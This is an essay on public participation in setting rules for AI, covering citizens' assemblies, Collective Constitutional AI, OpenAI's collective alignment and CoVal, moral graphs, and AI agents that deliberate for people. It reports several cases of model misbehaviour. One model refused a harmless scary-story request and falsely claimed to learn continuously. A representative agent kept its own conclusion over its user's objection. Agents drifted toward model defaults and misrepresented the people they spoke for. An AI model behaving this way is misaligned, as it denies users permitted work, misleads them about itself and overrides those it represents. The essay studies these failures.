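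The Snohomish County Council had agreed in advance to receive the assembly's recommendations and respond to them (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Jared Mead, a council member who backed the assembly, said the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). New America's notice for a November event where Mead was due to speak describes the recommendations but mentions no county law or policy based on them.

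### Do members have power or only a say?

Critics have warned that people invited to participate in AI may only be consulted. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People may improve a system through their labour or give opinions on it without gaining any control over it. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which they share power. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues similarly warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate.

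*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that most projects consulted people on limited aspects of a system. Few let them decide what to build or whether to build it.

The five cases differ a good deal on this point:

| Case | What members controlled | What others controlled |
|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Their own models and each group's share of the vote | Researchers designed the method, and employees chose the recipient |
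| Botender | The bot's instructions and when to put them into effect | Server administrators decided who had access |
| Wikipedia | Which bots may edit and what AI text is allowed | The Foundation runs the servers and builds features |
| Te Hiku | The recordings, the software and the licence | Companies can train on recordings from elsewhere |
| Snohomish | The wording of the recommendations | The organiser kept discussion within the set question, and the council decides |

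The criticism fits Snohomish best. Like the government consultations in Taiwan, Kentucky and California, the assembly is only at level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale of public control. It was asked how the county should use AI, although some members arrived thinking it should not use AI at all. One asked why they were there if the county already had so many tools. Jessica Rhodes, another member, said facilitators were dismissive when people raised the environmental effects of data centres.

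The criticism applies much less to Wikipedia and Te Hiku, because their members can refuse. Even before any consultation began, both groups had something that AI developers or site operators needed. Wikipedia depends on its editors' unpaid work, and Te Hiku holds recordings that would be expensive to replace. A well-designed workshop can't easily give the same leverage to residents who have nothing comparable to withhold, so better participation methods alone may not shift much power.

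Even when a community has strong control over its AI, a small part of the community may hold that control. Three people can change a bot that hundreds of others use, and Wikipedia's active editors make rules that affect far more readers. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that their software, Botender, can't overcome an existing hierarchy, since administrators who want sole control can restrict editing to themselves and lower the voting threshold to one. The only participant who did not want to keep using Botender was an administrator who wanted to remove tasks without other people's votes.

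The people who ran the Snohomish assembly defend its limits. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, says facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. She argues that this made the recommendations practical enough to become law. When Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals on their own time, the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. The county says it kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

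The defence of a narrow question is fairly convincing, since a county can't regulate the whole AI industry and a vague answer is easy to ignore. The reason for excluding staff is weaker, because members could have questioned them in public without letting them draft anything. Leaving the final decision with the council also has a democratic justification, since voters can remove its members. But the council could still agree beforehand that each recommendation will take effect unless a majority rejects it by a fixed date, which would raise the next assembly to level 2.

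Consultation can still inform officials. Mead told Sanford that most elected officials, including himself, had little idea how their government was using AI.

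## Can public input set the rules for general-purpose AI models?

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, affect far more people than one county's software does. But company staff write the rules for how these models should behave, called a constitution at Anthropic and the Model Spec at OpenAI. Both companies have experimented with public input.

Public input matters only if someone accurately turns people's opinions into written rules and the model then follows those rules, and either step can fail.

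### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers only invited people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam.
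2. Participants voted on short statements on a modified version of Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and people could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought training could not achieve. This left 275 statements.
4. They ranked these by group-informed consensus, the Polis score that rewards agreement across opinion groups, and kept the highest.
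5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.
6. Anthropic trained a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices provide feedback for further training.

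The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Polis had sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement that 85 per cent of each group agreed with would have scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and fallen just below the cut-off.

Majority support was not enough in this process, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group would have scored only 0.5, even though about 82 per cent of participants agreed with it.

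A bigger problem is that the scoring rule tends to remove the questions people disagree about. The final constitution left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. It has principles in favour of both the common good and human autonomy, but none on how to balance them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

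Some of the principles that were included are very vague, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". It is hard to see what a model could learn from these. Huang and colleagues consider the high level of agreement a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. This seems too optimistic, since people who all want an unbiased chatbot may still disagree about which answers are biased.

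The researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This was reasonable in 2023, but many AI agents can now send emails, so a new exercise would have good reason to let people vote on the statement.

### Did the public's constitution change the model?

Anthropic trained a second model on its own constitution, using the same data and settings, so that any differences between the models would come from the principles. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

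| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 75 | 58 |
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public's principles therefore had almost no effect on ability, but they did seem to reduce bias. On a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

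It is less clear whether the public model was safer. Human raters compared the models, and their scores for harm differed by 22 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53 per cent for one model. This difference is small and only just statistically significant. Readers also cannot tell which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the measure harmlessness in their text but harmfulness in their results table.

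Another test compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The public model's answers were less similar to Americans' answers, by two to three percentage points, at every point on the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted that, since they had asked for impartiality.

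Some replies show how a reasonable principle can go wrong in training. The public's constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Participants probably wanted a chatbot that did not frighten people, not one that refused to write horror stories. Another principle favoured replies that showed "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and misleadingly claimed to be continuously learning. The other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training.

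Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far models trained this way follow a specific principle. Its tests found that such models were good at following principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do. This is a concern for the public's constitution, because more than half of its principles encourage desired behaviour.

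The experiment also cannot show that public participation caused the fall in bias. The models had different principles, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves, although the case for asking the public is that they had not written one.

A useful follow-up would have been to show participants unlabelled replies from both models and ask which better matched what they had meant. This would have tested the whole process, from participants' opinions to the model's behaviour, and might have revealed the problem with scary stories.

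### OpenAI asks people to judge replies

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples of a model's behaviour (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

1. OpenAI prepared prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, each with four possible replies that reflected different views.
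2. Each participant ranked the replies to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices.
3. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.
4. Researchers looked for places where the people and the model disagreed and drafted changes to the Model Spec.
5. OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally and decided which to adopt.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

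The 80 per cent figure is encouraging but does not show that the public endorsed 80 per cent of the Model Spec. Participants did not review the document, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The company also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written rules. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

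The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. However, a researcher cannot read responses from millions of people, so a larger exercise would have to rely more on the automated method.

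### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, describes one adopted change to the rule on political persuasion. The earlier rule allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, including content about a particular politician or party, so a model could write a speech for a named candidate to give to all voters. The rule still forbids exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them.

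Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle, but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase, a website that covers AI models, gives the same account of both decisions.

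The adopted change clarified something the rules already seemed to allow, while the proposal on tailored political content would have changed the policy. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the higher levels of its rules, which include limits that neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, many of which individual users can already change.

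OpenAI has a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants considered each prompt separately, and someone who likes a leaflet written for farmers might object to a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. But this argument also shows that OpenAI had not yet learned what participants would think after considering the risk of such campaigns. It could have explained that risk and asked them again. OpenAI accepts that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input.

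It also did not show participants the final proposals, so some of the adopted wording may not be what they meant, even though it started from their rankings.

### CoVal records people's reasons

A ranking shows which reply someone prefers but not why, so OpenAI also asked participants in the same study what a good reply to each prompt should do or avoid. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results in *CoVal* as a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

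Participants rated six prepared criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, some wanted arguments on both sides, while others wanted the model to take a clear position. The full dataset keeps such conflicts. A shorter version, CoVal-core, usually has four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.

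To score a reply with the full dataset, the software adds up a value for each criterion the reply meets, then divides by the highest possible total. The value of a criterion is:

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at four on average is worth 4 × 2 = 8, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at eight. The formula prevents widely rated criteria from dominating, but it can give a lot of weight to one person with a strong view, because other participants never saw the criteria that people added themselves.

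Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new replies. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. Each person ranked three replies to each of up to 20 prompts, out of 140 in total. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The result was similar for original and new participants.

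The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better than individual rankings, partly because averaging many rankings removes individual quirks. They put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the crowd did, with almost no difference between the full dataset and the shorter version. A score can therefore predict the average preference fairly well while being a poor guide to what any particular person wants.

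The new replies were also unusually alike, because they were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it. That made the test harder. But one rewrite deliberately incorporated some of the criteria, so it is unclear how well the scores would predict preferences between ordinary replies.

Models can make mistakes in both choosing and applying the core criteria. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria favoured both a neutral tone without personal opinions and a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are difficult to reconcile. The scoring gave one of OpenAI's models credit for both, although the script it suggested left a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's belief.

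Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants and that a higher score is not always better. The dataset's main advantage is that people can inspect and challenge the criteria. If it gave only a ranking, a parent who disagreed with the result would have no stated reasons to dispute.

### Moral graphs

The criteria in CoVal are still preferences about particular replies. Moral graph elicitation asks what people think it is important to pay attention to in a situation, and which of those values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). It has three main steps:

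1. A chatbot asks someone how a model should respond to a difficult request, then keeps asking what lies behind the answer. It summarises the underlying value on a card.
2. Participants read about a person who used to follow one value in that situation and now follows another. They say whether the person has become wiser.
3. Software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one when enough people agree that the change was an improvement. The resulting network is the moral graph.

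Suppose someone asks a model for advice about an abortion. One participant might want the model to give firm moral guidance, and another might want it to help her identify people she can trust. If people who began with the first value often consider the second wiser, the graph ranks the second higher for that situation, though it might rank firm guidance higher in a different one.

In the trial, a representative sample of 500 Americans considered three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

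The method comes closer to people's considered preferences than a quick vote does, because participants have to explain their values and compare them with others. But it gives a language model a lot of influence, since the model conducts the interview and writes the cards and stories. A flattering story about a change of mind could make almost any value look wiser. The trial produced a graph and did not train a model, so it does not show whether a model would apply these values in conversations with users.

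### Who had the final say?

In both of the main cases, the company controlled the process and decided what to do with the results.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the public contributed | Statements and votes | Rankings and explanations |
| Who turned this into rules | Researchers | Researchers and a reasoning model |
| Who accepted the rules | Researchers, for an experimental model | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
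| Known effect on company rules | One principle used for a released model | Some changes to the Model Spec |

The Democracy Levels framework, the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, measures how much power an authority has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI was "arguably" a move from level 0 to level 1, because the public informed Anthropic's work but could not bind the company. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, about respect for disability rights, to train a model it released.

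The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding commitment to adopt the results could have raised it to level 3.

OpenAI's exercise also fits level 1. To reach level 2, OpenAI could have let participants approve final wording that would take effect unless a published ground for refusal applied, such as a serious risk to children. OpenAI might still have refused to allow tailored political content, but participants could have checked whether the refusal followed a rule that existed before the company knew what they wanted.

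Giving the public more power is not always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, whether the authority can commit to the result, and whether the public trusts and can scrutinise the arrangement. If participants are unrepresentative or poorly informed, a binding vote may only make a bad decision harder to reverse. Neither company's exercise included discussion between participants, so there was a good case for not making the results binding.

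A process with more power is also not necessarily more representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, a power that Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise, so they are at level 1.

Ovadya and colleagues argue that users should choose how their own AI behaves in most cases, but that the case for collective control is stronger when a decision substantially affects other people who cannot easily avoid the effects. Erotica for adults mostly affects the person who asks for it, at least if the safeguards for children work, whereas tailored political messages affect the voters who receive them and everyone else bound by the election result. The case for a public decision therefore seems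 stronger for political messages, but making that decision also requires a much better process than ranking four replies.

### What do the companies' current rules rest on?

Companies still write the rules themselves, with public input as one source among several. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Public input comes through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises such as collective alignment. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, but nobody outside the company can require one.

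In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts. Experts can point out problems a survey would miss, but they do not represent the public. Neither company has given a public body the power to approve or veto its rules.

Publishing the rules does help, because a document like OpenAI's Model Spec gives people something specific to criticise. Without one, users would struggle to tell whether a bad reply was a mistake or company policy. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests that check whether its models follow the Model Spec. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow it, partly because the document usually describes behaviour OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months.

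One proposal goes further and would give national AI models constitutions that the public could revise. Regular revision would address a weakness of both companies' exercises, which recorded opinions at one time about models that soon changed. National control would also let a country settle questions that a worldwide company has to answer for everyone. But a government might write the rules of revision to protect itself, particularly on political speech. The public would therefore need some control over when revisions happen and which topics they cover. That control would put the arrangement near the top of the Democracy Levels scale.

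### Reporting problems after release

People may not know what rules they want until they have used a model. Participants in these exercises considered either prompts that researchers had thought of or principles without examples. Everyday use reveals problems that neither would cover.

In 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting, a shared system for reporting such problems. Anyone who thought a particular AI system had treated them badly could submit a report. Analysts would combine the reports over time and look for patterns that no single user could see.

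Suppose people who use screen readers make up 2 per cent of a chatbot's users but send 10 per cent of the complaints about unusable answers. That is five times their share of users, so the chatbot may be failing them. They may also be more likely than others to report problems, which analysts could check by comparing how often each group complains about something that affects everyone equally, such as an outage. Comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of users would help small groups whose concerns might never reach the cut-off in a vote.

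Organised campaigns could send false reports, and people who do not notice that a model has misled them will not report it. Reports also identify problems without settling what the rule should be. If half of the people who complain say a model refuses too much and half say it refuses too little, somebody still has to decide when it should refuse.

A company that collects the reports itself could keep an embarrassing pattern private. An independent organisation could publish any patterns it found and ask the company to respond by a fixed date. The organisation could also give the most disputed cases to a randomly selected group of users, who would hear from experts and the people affected before recommending a change to the rules.

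## Can AI representatives stand in for members of a community?

A company that wanted public approval for every change to its model's rules would have to keep asking the same people for their time, as would a town with many decisions to make. An AI representative that knew residents' views could take part for them when they lacked the time.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that agents could discuss technical subjects that most people would need training to follow, and information that companies and governments cannot share widely. Agents could also vote on each proposal separately on a person's behalf, so someone who likes one party's tax policy and another's health policy would not have to pick one party. César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy".

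Developers can build an agent from an interview, a person's past votes or survey answers, or a profile of characteristics such as age and income. Gallup, the polling company, combines in-depth interviews with ordinary survey questions. An agent built from one person's data is often called a digital twin. The model has to infer more when it has less data from the person.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues, who built it, describe the protocol:

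1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text file, called its memory, which it uses in every deliberation.
2. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where its memory seems to cover the topic. The user can also choose a topic and give a longer interview about it.
3. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
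4. It reads the other opinions, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements.
5. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner. The software recalculates the result whenever someone changes an opinion or ranking.
6. A weekly email shows the user one of the agent's recent actions, which a model has picked as the likeliest to misrepresent them. The user can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it.

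When an agent proposes a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next check in. If an agent had ranked four statements A, B, C, D, a new statement E goes third, and the agent is counted as preferring E to C and D before it has compared them. This keeps the result up to date, but the result includes some placeholder votes.

### What Habermolt's users got

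Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory than when the user had just given an interview on the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the agents seem to have given the model's usual answer when they didn't have the user's.

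Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed whether each statement represented the agents better than a plain AI summary did, and whether it was specific enough to act on. The two most interesting methods scored as follows:

| | Beat the plain summary (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Specific enough to act on, out of 5 (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
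|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One prompt asking for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both fully representative and fully actionable. The OpenAI judge's scores strongly support this, but the Anthropic judge rated the specific statements as only slightly less representative than less specific ones, so being specific may reduce representativeness very little. The question remains open because the comparison covered only ten deliberations and no users rated the statements.

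Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Those who did often softened a claim, for instance by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", or added a consideration the agent had left out. The agents' instructions probably caused some of these errors, because they forbid hedging and tell the agent not to present both sides. One user pointed out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

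### Pluralistic agents

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a more structured protocol. An agent interviews each person about one AI policy topic. The agents then hold a text discussion, each sending one message per round. After every round, a separate AI called the Policy Writer revises a draft policy, and the last draft becomes the group's policy.

In early trials with simulated people, agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90 per cent of their own groups' policies, but also in 69 per cent of policies by groups they had no part in. The researchers therefore switched to a task that required trade-offs, in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on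 government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

The researchers measured an agent's influence by the similarity between the budget its person wanted and the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − (sum of the differences between the two budgets) / 2

If someone wants 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 30/30/20/20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

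In 6,000 simulated discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0 with a person's own group and 68.8 with other groups. Having an agent in the room was therefore worth about six points. But the instructions given to the agent also mattered:

- Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words would gain about 3.4 points over one told to write five.
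- An agent told to be as uncooperative as possible gained about three points over one told to be as cooperative as possible.
- Stating the person's preferred percentages added 2.5 points.
- Speaking last in each round added nearly two points over speaking first.

The same patterns appeared in 5,947 discussions that mixed models from five companies, where agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and agents built on Mistral Large the least. People who write better instructions or use a better model would get more of what they want, which is a serious problem for equal influence. An organiser could fix the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but would find it harder to regulate stubbornness.

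Agents that exaggerated their person's preferences did no better than agents that reported them accurately, and did worse in the mixed discussions. People might still exaggerate to their own agents during the interview, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses that choice with game theory.

### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three processes in random order. In one, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 6.9 out of ten with the agents, 7.6 with taking part directly and 6.1 with the single AI.

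Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on which measure they use:

| Measure | Direct participation's lead over single AI | Agents' lead over single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
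| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

(The leads are in standard deviations.) On every measure, people liked agents more than the single AI.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Eighty per cent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

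The comparison favors agents in one respect, because taking part directly meant debating four AI agents that played invented people, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. Nobody tried a discussion with other humans. When the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer a discussion with other humans or agents, opinion split evenly. No real budget depended on the result.

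### Can an agent predict what one person thinks?

People's satisfaction with an agent does not show that it is accurate. Accuracy can mean that an agent predicts one person's answers, that a set of agents reproduces the spread of opinion in a population, or that the agents reach the decision the people would have reached. Agents can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, if a town's residents each had an accurate agent and the agents were swapped among them, the agents would still reproduce the spread of opinion perfectly but would misrepresent almost everyone.

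An early test of individual prediction used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs of policies from a set of 67, taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. In 2024 Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained six language models on some of these choices and asked them to predict the rest. The models did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The bundle rule is a weak baseline, but it is the relevant comparison if the alternative is voting for a party's whole programme.

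Later results for digital twins have been disappointing. Peng and colleagues (2025), as summarised in the research notes *synthetic respondents*, compared twins with the people they were built from on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The average correlation was 0.20, so a twin's answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on another study that found twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

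The participants who felt accurately represented by their pluralistic agents had just been interviewed by those agents about the question at hand, while a twin usually has to extrapolate from answers about something else. This may explain why the results differ. People may also accept an opinion that sounds like them without asking whether they would have written it.

### Can agents reproduce the spread of opinion?

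Agents that misrepresent individual people can also misrepresent a town as a whole, because their errors often don't cancel out. The Pew Research Center, which runs large surveys in the United States, tested surveys of digital twins in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

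Agents built from demographic profiles may also misstate a group's views. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group. Their answers were worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Telling an agent that its user is poor and left school early may therefore make it less accurate.

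A test in South Korea led to a similar conclusion with newer models, including one from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 640 AI agents simulating Koreans on eight policy questions with national surveys. The average gap was 29 percentage points. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the agents got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Giving each agent a life story as well as demographic details did not help.

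Some evidence is more favorable to AI stand-ins. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a study led by the London School of Economics in which AI polling fell within the range of results from seven survey services. That range may have been wide, because the services included samples recruited through Facebook and Instagram. The study was also supported by Electric Twin, which sells synthetic data. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has the opposite interest. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 US Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by a typical 8.3 points, while polling averages missed it by 6.4.

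The Brazilian study suggests a safer use, in which the model extends people's answers instead of replacing them. Gudiño and colleagues took a random sample of participants and used a model to fill in the choices those people had not made. This gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences than the sample alone.

### How small errors can flip a vote

Suppose 1,000 residents each have an agent, and the agents vote on closing the high street to cars all day. Among the 800 residents who can walk easily, the agents mistake 40 supporters for opponents and 40 opponents for supporters, so these errors cancel out. But they also mistake 40 opponents for supporters among the 200 who cannot walk far, perhaps because those residents never mentioned that they get lifts to the pharmacy.

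| | Residents in favour | Agents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who can walk easily | 460 | 460 |
| 200 who cannot walk far | 20 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 480 | 520 |

The agents approve the closure, which the residents would have rejected, even though 88 per cent of the agents vote as their residents would have. The error is four points overall but 20 points for people who cannot walk far. Errors of this size are realistic. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the company's first study found synthetic results within four points of the truth overall, but errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30.

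Random errors can also flip a very close vote. If 505 residents are in favour and 495 against, and each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the agents will fail to produce a majority in favour about a third of the time. This risk almost disappears with 100,000 residents split in the same proportions, because random errors cancel out more fully in larger groups. Errors concentrated in one group don't cancel out in this way, and better methods may not remove them. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that even the strongest synthetic polling method the company could build made systematic errors for subgroups.

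A town could guard against this by asking a random sample of residents to vote in person, with extra people from groups whose votes the agents may predict poorly. If the margin in the agents' vote were smaller than the agents' error in the sample, the town should hold an ordinary vote.

### Would the agents reach the same decision?

Even agents that start with the right opinions might not reach the decision that people would reach after talking. Jarrett and colleagues (2025) proposed that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. According to Low and colleagues, they showed that language models trained for the purpose can approximate this when a group is seeking consensus.

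Jang and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They put simulated Koreans in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and let them debate for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides, but they seem to have drifted towards the model's default position rather than persuaded one another. For five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place when the researchers hid everyone else's messages and let each agent talk only to itself. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimously in favour also ended close to groups that began unanimously against.

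The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's opinions at the start nor the way those opinions changed. This is the closest test so far of whether agents can replace a deliberating public, though the models ran without extended reasoning, and better settings might help.

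An organiser could also repeat this test. Agents could interview the members of a citizens' assembly before its first meeting, then deliberate among themselves while the members met. Comparing the two sets of recommendations would show whether the agents had reached the same decision as the members.

### Has someone who can correct an agent taken part?

Habermolt's users have more control than the people represented in a synthetic survey, because they can correct their agents. In a synthetic survey, a model answers for types of people who never agreed to it and cannot object. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center says the centre interviews only real people, and cites both ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them.

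A right to correct what an agent writes means little if almost nobody uses it. The 83 Habermolt users who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied with what the agent wrote, or may never have read it. Low and colleagues cannot tell which, but they could find out by asking a random sample of users for their opinion on a topic before showing them the agent's version.

Checking also becomes harder as an agent does more. If it joins 20 deliberations a month, the weekly emails will show its user about four of its actions. Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it writes in future, so the user has to find and fix each earlier opinion separately. Withdrawing an opinion makes Habermolt recalculate the group statement, but cannot undo a decision a council has already made. If agents discuss confidential information, as Anthis and colleagues suggest they could, their users may be unable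 to check them at all.

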